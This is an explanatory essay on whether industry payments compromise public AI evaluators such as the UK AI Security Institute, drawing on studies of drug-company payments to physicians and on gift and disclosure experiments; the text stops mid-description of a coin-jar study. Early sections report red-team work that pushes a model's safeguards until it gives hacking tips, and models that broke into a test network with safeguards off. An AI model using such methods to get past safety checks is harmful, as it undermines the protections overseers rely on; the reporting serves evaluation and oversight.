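# Industry payments and the independence of public AI evaluation and advisory bodies

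## What are public AI evaluators and advisers, and what does independence mean?

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. A public evaluator is a government body that tests what a company's model can do, often before the company releases it. For example, it may test whether the model will help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. An advisory body gives governments an expert view of the evidence but does no testing. Both kinds of body can have ties to the companies they judge, which may supply money, computing, early access to models, or staff. Medicine has had similar ties for decades. Drug companies pay physicians who then choose which drugs to prescribe, and many studies have examined the effects of those payments.

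One such tie in AI is between the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from testing two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. In February 2026 OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million to a fund that AISI runs for research on making AI systems act as intended, out of a total of over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

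The published results show no sign that the pledge affected the test. The fund pays for research projects, not testing, and the finding was alarming. However, a finding that a model can break into a well-defended network also shows that the model is very capable, which its maker may not mind. Outsiders also cannot compare the results with what AISI would have reported if OpenAI had pledged nothing.

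### The main bodies

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety. It was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI spent its early years in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its official government page now places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. AISI's own website reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The chancellor announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

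AISI produces test results and research papers, gives grants to outside scientists, and provides free testing software that other evaluators use. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes how the institute's "red team" attacks a model's safeguards until they give way, then passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Britain's security agencies and allied governments also read the institute's work. In late November 2026, its directors wrote directly to the head of government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so the public sees only part of its output.

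The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power over companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed. Accounts differ on how much AISI sees even in ordinary times. The institute claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but the article in The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

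The American counterpart is on its third name. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

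The centre's work changed little with its latest change of name. The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The same office that tests the companies' products is also to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

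The centre produces model assessments and technical guidance. NIST's list of its work includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, joint work with AISI, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The likely readers of the guidance are developers and other evaluators, while readers of the assessments include federal agencies that buy AI systems. The centre cannot order a company to do anything, and it has existed by executive decision. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That figure comes from an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also found that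 the centre had stopped publishing its research and that a White House office now wanted informal reports from its officials.

The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with legal powers over developers. It is part of the European Commission and supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require changes. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office also produces guidelines for companies, and it organised the drafting of a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Because of these powers, the office does not depend on developers' goodwill for access to their models,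 but it still has to hire people who understand them.

The last two bodies in the group are international. One is a network of such institutes that dates from November 2024 and whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with a new focus on the science of measurement. Its *Best Practice* is a non-binding guide to automated tests for third-party evaluators, and is typical of the network's output. The chapters explain how to choose, design, run and debug a test, and none is about the evaluator's funding.

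The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is an advisory body that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The job of its 40 members is to assess how AI is changing people's lives so that governments negotiate on the best available evidence. The panel writes reports for member states and has no power over companies. The United Nations quotes its secretary-general, António Guterres, as promising "rigorous, independent scientific insight" from the panel. Nearly every body of this kind makes a similar promise, but no one can check whether it is kept without first defining "independent".

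### Conflict of interest, bias, corruption and capture

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine. The primary interest is what a professional's judgement is supposed to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

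For a tester at AISI, the primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do, for the benefit of the government and the public. Secondary interests might include the next contribution to the institute's research fund, early access to the next model, or a future job at the company whose model is being tested.

On this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it sways anyone's judgement, so pointing one out is not an accusation. Thompson did not think secondary interests were wrong in themselves. Physicians need incomes and scientists need grants, and the problem arises only when these interests weigh too heavily in a decision that should depend on other things. Thompson also argued that when professionals say no payment would ever influence them, other people usually cannot tell whether that is true, because motives are hard to see and often mixed. A rule that required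 proof of influence would therefore almost never apply.

Thompson's tests of how serious a conflict is include the size of the secondary interest, how much discretion the professional has, and how much harm a bad judgement could do. Discretion matters a great deal in AI evaluation because testers choose the tasks, rewrite the prompts between runs and decide when to stop. The network's *Best Practice* warns that a test can badly underestimate a model without enough "capability elicitation", the work of drawing out what the model is able to do. AISI's red team, for example, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT, according to The Star. A team that gave up after four hours would presumably have reported that the safeguards held. It would have falsified nothing, and readers of its report would have had little reason for suspicion.

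Conflict of interest is easily confused with bias and corruption. Bias is a tendency to favour one side in the judgement itself, and it can have many sources. Attachment to a theory can bias a researcher who has no financial ties, and even someone with many ties may judge fairly. Corruption is the abuse of a position for private gain, as when an official takes a bribe for a favourable report. It requires a wrongful act, but a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything.

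Regulatory capture happens to institutions. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserve the term for cases in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. One lenient decision does not meet this standard, nor does a policy that happens to suit an industry that did nothing to bring it about. Strictly speaking, the term fits the EU AI Office better than AISI or CAISI, which do not regulate. An evaluator without legal powers could still experience something close to capture if companies determined which dangers it tests for and which results it publishes.

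CAISI's double role creates a different kind of problem. Its official duties include both testing American models and defending American developers abroad, so in Thompson's terms, two primary interests conflict. No outside payment is involved, and rules about gifts or shareholdings would not reduce the conflict.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors, who check the accounts of the companies that pay them, have long distinguished two kinds of independence. Independence in fact means that the auditor is free of influence and reaches the conclusion that the evidence supports. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew about the auditor's ties to the client would not doubt the auditor's objectivity, so an auditor can lack it even when the audit is honest.

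Independence in fact and the appearance of independence can exist separately. OpenAI's pledge might have had no effect on AISI's testers. The institute would then have been independent in fact, but a sceptic could still reasonably ask about the money. An evaluator with no questionable funding might still go easy on a company because its staff hope to work there.

The appearance of independence matters because readers of a test report can see the testers' ties but not their thinking. It matters more for AISI and CAISSI than for a regulator, which can still issue fines when people distrust it. The institutes have no power to compel, so they have influence only so far as ministers, companies and the public believe their findings.

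### Channels of influence and the safeguards against them

Companies can form ties with an evaluator through money, computing, model access and staff. Money is the most familiar and comes as grants, donations or fees. Companies usually provide computing in kind, as goods or services instead of cash. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are to provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury. Model access has no close equivalent in medicine, because anyone can buy a licensed drug and study it, but only the developer can provide a model that is not yet on the market. Staff also move between companies and government, sometimes on secondment, a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while still employed, and often paid, by another. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, used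 to lead the governance team at OpenAI.

Several safeguards address different parts of the problem. Disclosure means revealing a tie to the people who rely on the judgement it could affect. Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a personal interest in it. Divestment means giving up the interest, usually by selling it. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI and an early backer of Anthropic, divested after joining the institute. The Star reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and possibly $900 billion by May 2026, so the sale may have cost Hogarth a great deal of money.

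A cooling-off period is a fixed time after a person leaves a post during which they may not take certain jobs or handle certain matters. A ban forbids a tie outright, as when an employer prohibits its staff from accepting any gift, whatever its value.

The remaining two safeguards change who pays and who chooses. Pooled funding combines money from many payers into one fund, so that no payer chooses or pays its own assessor. AISI's research fund also has many contributors, but it isn't this kind of safeguard because it pays for research, not assessments. Under third-party assignment, someone with no stake in the result picks each company's assessor. In AI, this would determine who does the testing, but without a legal right of access, the developer would still decide how much of the model the tester sees.

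## Do small payments change what physicians prescribe, and why?

All of these safeguards are based on the assumption that even a small payment can sway an honest person's judgement. US physicians are a good group to test this on. They choose drugs for other people, often from several that would work about equally well, and public records show which companies paid them and what they prescribed.

### What Open Payments records

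Open Payments is a public database that the US government has kept since August 2013 under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act. Drug and device companies must report what they give to physicians and teaching hospitals. Each entry lists the company, the recipient, the date, the amount and the type of payment, such as a meal, a trip or a speaking fee. If the company was promoting a particular drug at the time, the entry normally lists the drug too.

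Researchers combine these entries with records from Medicare Part D, the federal programme that helps pay for prescription drugs, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Part D files list how often each physician prescribed each drug in a given year. Researchers can then match physicians across the two sets of records and check whether those who received a lunch from a drug's maker prescribed more of that drug than colleagues who did not.

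The combined data cover only a physician's Medicare patients. The public files contain no diagnoses, so researchers cannot tell whether a prescription was right for the patient. The files also record the price of a meal but not what the sales representative said during it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the food from the effect of the conversation.

### Lunches worth less than $20

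The best-known study of this kind is *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries*, published by DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2016. They studied meals because these make up roughly 80% of industry payments by number. They used the first five months of Open Payments data, from August to December 2013, and Part D prescriptions for all of 2013. They looked at the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes: statins (which lower cholesterol), two groups of heart and blood-pressure drugs, and a group of antidepressants.

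The sample was 279,669 physicians, each of whom had written more than 20 Medicare prescriptions in one of the four classes, according to *When Industry Pays for Meals*, from the cardiology news site TCTMD. Companies made 63,524 payments to them in connection with the four drugs, so at least three-quarters of the physicians received none. Of the payments, 95% were meals, with an average value of less than $20.

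Physicians who had accepted a single meal prescribed more of the promoted drug in all four classes. DeJong and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios. The odds are the chance that a prescription is for the promoted drug divided by the chance that it is for another drug in the class. An odds ratio of 1.18 means that these odds were 18% higher among physicians who had accepted a meal. The last column of the table roughly estimates what each odds ratio means in practice, starting from the promoted drug's average share across all physicians.

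| Promoted drug | Class | Average share of prescriptions in the class | Odds ratio with one meal | Approximate share with one meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | Statins | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic) | Cardioselective beta-blockers | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (Benicar) | ACE inhibitors and ARBs | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | SSRIs and SNRIs | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

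The large odds ratio for desvenlafaxine corresponds to less than one extra prescription in every hundred. Across thousands of physicians, a change of that size can easily cover what a company spends on the lunches. It can also matter to patients. DeJong told TCTMD that the median Part D patient paid $1 a month for a preferred generic drug, while average monthly prices were $38 for preferred brand-name drugs and $80 for non-preferred ones.

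The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for specialty, region, practice size, years since medical school and other factors, including how often each physician prescribed brand-name drugs in general. This last adjustment makes it less likely that the result merely reflects a general preference for brand-name drugs among physicians who accept industry meals.

Physicians who received more meals, or meals costing more than $20, had still higher rates of prescribing. Costlier meals were linked to only a small further increase, with odds ratios of 1.02 to 1.13, and desvenlafaxine did not follow the pattern, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* (2016). A conference abstract from the American College of Physicians (ACP), apparently on the same project, also covers honoraria, which are fees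 for services such as speaking. Honoraria averaged $1,065, and physicians who received them had odds ratios of 1.20 to 2.03. That range is about the same as for a single cheap meal, although the honoraria were worth more than fifty times as much.

### How consistent is the pattern?

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) searched for every study of the same link up to September 2020 for their review, *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* They included 36 studies, which contained 101 analyses. In 30 of the studies, every analysis linked payments to more prescribing of the payer's drug, to higher costs or to more use of branded drugs. The other six had both positive and null results. Across all 36 studies, 89 of the 101 analyses were positive.

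An earlier review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017), covers a wider range of contacts, including visits from sales representatives, free samples and sponsored courses. It includes 19 studies, the oldest from 1972. In 15 of them, contact with companies was consistently associated with more inappropriate prescribing, lower-quality prescribing or higher costs. Pooling the six studies with suitable data gave an odds ratio of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 3.50). The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality. Half of the 19 studies had about 200 participants or fewer, and none measured patients' health outcomes.

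There are some exceptions. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, another systematic review, reports no significant link between attending industry-paid lunches and asking a hospital to stock the company's drug. Physicians who had taken money to attend symposia or do research made such requests more often. However, asking a hospital to change its drug list is rarer and more public than writing a prescription, so a lunch could plausibly affect what physicians prescribe without affecting what they ask hospitals to stock.

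Mitchell and colleagues judged that 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. All 36 were observational, meaning that the researchers did not decide who got paid. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. The reviewers still thought a causal effect was likely, for two reasons. Nine studies had checked whether prescribing rose after the payment, and all nine found that it did. Another 25 had checked whether larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing, and all found that they did.

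The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a company that spends the most on physicians who already prescribe its drugs the most would produce the same pattern even if its payments had no effect.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Sales representatives have limited time and money, so they have good reason to spend both on physicians who already prescribe their drug or seem about to. If they do, payments and prescriptions will be correlated whether or not the meals persuade anyone. DeJong and colleagues described their result as an association, not as cause and effect. The order of events is also hard to establish from their data, because the meals took place between August and December but the prescriptions were from the whole year, so many of the prescriptions came before the meals.

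The same problem affects *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia*. Prescribers in Washington who accepted gifts wrote an average of two more prescriptions per patient than those who accepted none. Even those who received less than $500 a year in gifts wrote more expensive prescriptions, at $114 each compared with $85 for those who accepted none. The researchers think influence is the likeliest explanation, but they acknowledge that companies may have picked out prescribers who already favoured expensive drugs. They add that gifts would still help to keep those habits going, which may be true, but comparing prescribers who accepted gifts with those who didn't cannot show it.

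*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* gives an idea of how much targeting can contribute to the prescribing gap between paid and unpaid physicians. It compares 102,590 physicians, matched so that those who had received payments for the drugs in 2016 resembled those who had not. In 2017, the patients of paid physicians had 57.8 more insulin claims per physician than those of unpaid physicians. But when the researchers compared the change in each physician's prescribing from 2016 to 2017, the paid group was ahead by only 2.4 claims, so nearly all of the gap existed before 2017.

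The true effect probably lies between the two figures. The larger one includes every difference between the two groups that the matching missed. The smaller one leaves out any effect the payments had already had during 2016, or in earlier years if the same physicians were being paid then. Still, the 57.8 on its own greatly exaggerates what a year of payments does.

### Studies that try to isolate the cause

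An ideal experiment would choose at random which physicians get lunches. No one has done this on a large scale, so economists have looked for situations that come close.

In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021), Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller compared physicians with their own past behaviour, using payments from 2013 to 2015. They tracked how much of a drug each physician prescribed in the months before and after its maker paid them. Before the payment, prescribing followed much the same trend among physicians who were about to be paid and those who were not. Afterwards, the paid physicians prescribed more of the drug. A long-standing preference for the drug could not explain the increase, because it would have affected prescribing in both periods.

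This is much better evidence than a comparison between different physicians. Prescribing could still rise for another reason if a representative visits just as a physician is opening a new clinic or taking on more patients. But then it would often have started to rise before the payment, and the researchers found no sign that it had.

Carey, Lieber and Miller also collected evidence on how well the drugs in three major classes worked. They found that physicians moved towards slightly less effective drugs after a payment, but the difference was probably too small to matter clinically. When five major drugs lost their patents, paid physicians moved patients to the cheap generic versions just as quickly as unpaid physicians did, which suggests that the payments had not created lasting loyalty.

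The other approach is to find payments that rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the physician's own habits. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Physician-Industry Interactions*, used the conflict-of-interest policies of academic medical centres. When a large teaching hospital restricts contact with drug companies, it also affects independent physicians nearby who aren't covered by the policy. Sales representatives, for example, have less reason to visit the area, so those physicians may get fewer lunches. Because the hospital's policy changed their payments, any accompanying change in their prescribing is more likely to be an effect of the payments.

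Economists call this an instrumental-variables design. It depends on the assumption that the hospital's policy affects nearby physicians only through payments. If a strict hospital also changes local opinion about expensive drugs, perhaps because its staff train or advise the physicians around it, the method will overstate the effect of the payments.

In the 2018 version of the research, the average payment raised prescribing of the company's drug by 73%. The data covered about 15,000 cardiologists and the statin market in 2011 and 2012, according to *Why Your Doctor Shouldn't Accept That Sandwich*, from Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. That piece puts the extra spending on statins at $67 million in 2011 (a 26% increase) and $65 million in 2012 (a 33% increase).

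An increase of 73% is much larger than the table above implies for rosuvastatin, another statin. One would normally expect the table's figures to be higher, because targeting tends to inflate a simple correlation. The two studies cover different physicians and years, so they may not conflict. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, estimates effects that vary by physician and finds that companies aim their payments at those who respond most. This may also help explain the gap, because an estimate based on the physicians companies choose to pay will then be higher than the effect of buying lunch for a physician picked at random.

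Together, these two studies make it unlikely that companies merely reward physicians who would have prescribed the drug anyway. There is much less agreement about the size of the effect. It seems to depend on the drug and the physician, and the evidence here doesn't support a single estimate of how much a lunch changes prescribing.

### Three explanations for the effect of a small gift

A $20 meal is worth little to a US physician, so any effect on prescribing is surprising. Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for policy.

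The simplest explanation is that the representative brings information as well as food. On this view, a physician who learns about a new drug over lunch would also have prescribed more of it after hearing the same information without the lunch, and the meal only gives the representative time to present it.

Another explanation is reciprocity, the widespread sense that favors should be returned. The physician knows the company has been generous and feels some obligation towards it, or simply likes it more. Anthropologists and sociologists have described such obligations in many societies. People can feel obliged even when they did not ask for the gift and understand why it was given.

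Jason Dana and George Loewenstein put forward a third explanation in *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry* (2003). They drew on psychological research into self-serving bias, the tendency to reach conclusions that suit one's own interests while sincerely trying to be fair. The evidence for a company's drug seems a little stronger to a physician with this bias than it otherwise would, even though the physician has not decided to return a favour. Dana and Loewenstein argued that people cannot correct for the bias by trying harder, because it is unconscious, and that limiting the size of gifts would not solve the problem.

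Physicians' self-reports fit this third explanation fairly well. In a 1992 study, which both Brax and colleagues and *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* include, drug companies invited groups of ten physicians to all-expenses-paid symposia at attractive resorts. Prescribing of the two promoted drugs roughly tripled afterwards, yet the physicians insisted that the trips had made no difference. In a 2001 survey of medical residents, 39% believed that company gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84% believed that they affected other physicians. These answers cannot all be right, but they do not prove that the bias is unconscious, since a physician who knew that a trip had swayed them might not want to admit it.

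Prescribing records cannot show why a lunch might change what a physician prescribes. A real lunch combines food, information, company and the prospect of more lunches, and any of these could be responsible. To measure the effect of the gift alone, researchers have to remove the other elements.

### The Munich gift experiments

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt tried to do this in a laboratory at the University of Munich. Their experiments, reported in *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017), involved 740 students in all, according to the American Economic Association's summary (AEA, *You owe me*, 2017). The working paper, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), describes the design in detail and reports results from the first 356 students.

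Each round had four players: a client, a decision maker who bought a product on the client's behalf, and two producers competing for the sale. The products were lotteries. For example, one might give the client 5 or 11 points with equal probability, while the other gave 3 or 17.

1. The computer picked one of the two producers and gave that producer an extra token.
2. The producer could keep the token or pass it to the decision maker, in which case it doubled to two tokens. The decision maker could not refuse it.
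3. The decision maker then saw both lotteries and chose one for the client. The decision maker earned a fixed wage of 20 tokens whatever the choice, and the instructions were to do what was best for the client.
4. The producer whose product the decision maker chose earned 16 tokens, and the other producer earned nothing.

The players were anonymous and met new partners in every round, so no one could expect another gift from the same producer. Producers never learned which product the decision maker had picked. They decided whether to give a gift before they knew the quality of their own product, so a gift carried no information about it. This design rules out education and the prospect of future business as explanations, so any effect must come from the gift itself.

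When gifts were impossible, decision makers chose what their clients wanted in 92% of cases. They chose the selected producer's product 34% of the time, because it was more often the worse of the two. That share doubled to 68% when the producer gave the gift. It fell to 21% when the producer could have given the gift but kept it, because decision makers punished producers for withholding a gift that no producer owed them.

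In some rounds, the gift-giver's product was so much worse that no sensible person could have preferred it. Decision makers chose it less than 10% of the time without a gift, but nearly half the time after one. The effect was somewhat smaller in the larger data set behind the published article. Malmendier and Schmidt's online appendix reports that a gift raised the share choosing the giver's product by 29 percentage points on average, and by 27 points when the product was this much worse.

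In another version of the experiment, there was no client, and the decision makers bought the product for themselves with their own money. They favored the gift giver far less. A gift still had some influence when the two products were close in value, but when the giver's product was much worse, the effect disappeared and fewer than 5% chose it.

Malmendier and Schmidt explain this with a small change to the usual economic model of people who care about others. Suppose that the decision maker gives everyone else's earnings the same weight, α, which is less than the weight on their own. A gift multiplies the weight on the giver by some number k, which is greater than 1. If the giver's product is worse for the client by Δ points, the decision maker will choose it when the extra concern for the giver's 16 tokens outweighs the client's loss:

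k > 1 + Δ/16

For a product that is 6 points worse, k must be above about 1.4, so a modest increase in goodwill is enough. When decision makers buy for themselves, the loss falls on them and counts in full, and the condition becomes:

k > 1 + Δ/(16α)

If α is a quarter, k must now be above 2.5. On this account, a gift works best when someone else bears the cost, as an insurer or patient usually does when a physician prescribes.

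Almost all the decision makers agreed that the producer had given the gift to influence them, and most rejected the idea that the producer was just being nice. At the end, the researchers asked them how often they had chosen what the client wanted, and paid them more for accurate answers. Their average estimate was 64.0%, and the true figure was 63.9%. About 63% said that the gift had strongly influenced their decisions.

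These answers favour reciprocity over self-serving bias, at least in this setting. People who had convinced themselves that the worse product was better would have overestimated how well they had served their clients. The decision makers did think that others had done worse than they had, with an average estimate of 57.9%, so they showed a milder form of the medical residents' self-flattery. The lotteries were also easy to compare, whereas a choice between two blood-pressure drugs leaves more room for self-deception, so Dana and Loewenstein's explanation may apply better there.

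### What happened when gifts were disclosed or larger

Malmendier and Schmidt then tested two common remedies, disclosure and punishment. With disclosure, clients could see whether the producer had given a gift and which product the decision maker had chosen, and the decision makers knew this. In the published estimates, decision makers favoured the gift-giver only about 7 percentage points less often than without disclosure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was about the same when clients could also punish the decision maker.

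The one possible exception was the very bad products, for which disclosure reduced the effect of the gift by about 20 percentage points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Being watched may discourage the most blatant favours. Disclosure laws may have worked differently in practice, since patients and competitors can respond to what they read in ways that these clients could not.

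The other remedy was a limit on the size of gifts. To test whether small gifts are safer, the researchers tripled the gift to six tokens, almost a third of the decision maker's wage. Producers gave it 92% of the time, compared with about 71% before. But in the working paper, decision makers chose the giver's product in only 50% of cases, down from 68%, possibly because they had come to expect the gift and so felt less grateful for it, or because a large gift looks more like a bribe, which some people resist. Only 42% of decision makers now said the gift had influenced them.

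Schmidt and others have concluded that limits on the size of gifts may be useless or even harmful. The larger gift was about 13 percentage points less effective in the published estimates, but the difference was only marginally significant, so the claim of harm needs some caution. Studies of real physicians mostly find the opposite, with more prescribing after more or costlier meals, although costlier meals may also come with longer conversations or go to better customers. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt that a gift is harmless because it is small.

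A financial incentive worked better, but only for the clients who offered it. When clients could offer the decision maker a share of their earnings, those who did received much better service, and gifts no longer led decision makers to choose the very bad products for them. Only about a quarter of clients made the offer. Decision makers seemed to resent the clients who didn't, and after a gift they chose the very bad product for these clients two-thirds of the time.

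The players in the laboratory game were students who earned about €12.50 each, had no professional training or code of ethics, and were spending small amounts of a stranger's money. Physicians who harm a patient have far more to feel guilty about, which should weaken the effect of a gift. But the game also left out the continuing relationship that makes a real gift hard to ignore. DeJong described to TCTMD how difficult it is to turn away a representative "you've known for 15 years" who has brought lunch for the whole staff. The experiments show that a gift can influence people even when it comes with no information or future rewards, but they cannot show how much of the effect in medicine comes from the gift itself.

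### Do the meals teach physicians anything useful?

Drug companies defend their promotional spending as a way to give physicians scientific and educational information. Physicians do need to hear about new drugs from someone, and R. Adams Dudley, senior author on the meals study, told TCTMD that there "isn't a formalized mechanism" in the US for teaching them. Without visits from drug company representatives, some patients might wait longer for a treatment that would help them.

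If the meals mainly educate physicians, the extra prescriptions should tend to be good ones. One way to check is to look at drugs that have little to recommend them. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* does this for 667,278 physicians who prescribed under Medicare Part D. The researchers picked expensive drugs that seemed to add nothing to a market already full of alternatives. They included Kombiglyze XR and Azor, each of which combines two existing medicines in one pill. Physicians who had received any industry payment were more likely to prescribe such drugs, and the link was stronger when the drug's own manufacturer had paid them.

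This counts against the educational defence, though not decisively. A single pill is easier to take than two, so some patients will take their medicine more reliably. The study also compares paid physicians with unpaid ones, and companies may have sought out physicians who already preferred expensive drugs.

Cancer treatment allows a stricter test, because guidelines are fairly clear about when certain drugs are a poor choice. In a 2023 BMJ study, Aaron Mitchell, who led the 2021 review, and colleagues examined Medicare patients at risk of receiving one of four kinds of unnecessary or low-value treatment. One was denosumab, a bone drug, for men with a type of prostate cancer in which guidelines do not recommend it. Another was nab-paclitaxel, a costly version of an older chemotherapy drug, for cancers in which it has not proved better. The other two were drugs to boost white blood cells in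 patients at low risk of infection, and branded drugs that had a cheaper equivalent.

The researchers compared each oncologist's patients by whether the oncologist had recently received payments from the drug's maker. Oncologists used denosumab and nab-paclitaxel more when they had recently been paid, but their use of the other two did not clearly differ. The result for denosumab is hard to explain as education, because a physician who learned more about the evidence should have used the drug less in these patients.

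The best evidence for the defence comes from statins. *No Free Lunch?* examines both how payments changed statin prescribing and whether patients gained or lost overall. Payments shift patients towards expensive branded drugs, at great cost to them and to whoever pays for their care. But too few people take statins, because of high prices and other obstacles, and payments bring prescribing closer to the ideal level.

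Whether the payments harm consumers depends on how much physicians underprescribe. According to Penn LDI, the 2018 version put the loss to consumers at $190 million, unless the meals had given enough information to cardiologists who were prescribing too few statins. For the later version, Grennan and colleagues used clinical data to estimate the underprescribing, and concluded that, at the level they found, the payments left consumers better off. The estimate relies on a detailed economic model of one class of drugs. It would also support the defence of payments even if physicians learned nothing from the meals, because a cardiologist who prescribes a statin out of gratitude still helps a patient who needed one.

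Whether a payment influences prescribing is a separate question from whether it harms patients. Cardiologists and oncologists both seem to have changed their prescribing in the direction the payer wanted. The change suited many patients in the case of statins, but not in the case of denosumab. In Thompson's terms, a secondary interest affected the judgement in both cases, and patients had to rely on the company's interest coinciding with their own.

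Dudley has suggested a way to separate the effect of teaching physicians about new drugs from the effect of buying them lunch. The federal agency that runs Medicare could pay for the teaching itself, with less commercial involvement, and then measure whether physicians prescribed too much or too little of the drugs. If most of the benefit comes from information, government-funded teaching should produce it too.

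## Does disclosing a payment correct its influence?

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires drug companies to disclose the lunches they buy for physicians, but doesn't stop them from buying the lunches. Lawmakers, journals and professional bodies have often chosen disclosure as the remedy for other conflicts of interest too, partly because it leaves existing arrangements almost unchanged.

Disclosure could reduce the influence of a payment. Readers and patients who know about the payment could put less weight on the advice, and physicians who know that their payments will become public could turn them down or prescribe more carefully. Experiments on audiences have had mostly discouraging results. The evidence that disclosure changes the behaviour of people who have something to disclose is stronger, although studies disagree widely about how much.

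### Why it is hard to correct for a bias

A patient who learns that a drug company pays their physician still has to work out whether the money affected their prescription, and by how much. In the doctoral thesis *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain argues that most people are poorly equipped to do this. They think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, so they underestimate how much unconscious bias can distort a sincere adviser's advice.

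People also struggle to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the US. Before answering, each student saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

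### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how disclosure affects both advisers and the people they advise. Cain's thesis describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which went to an estimator.

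Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. The advisers' pay depended on their group:

- Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator could read this in a note under the advice.
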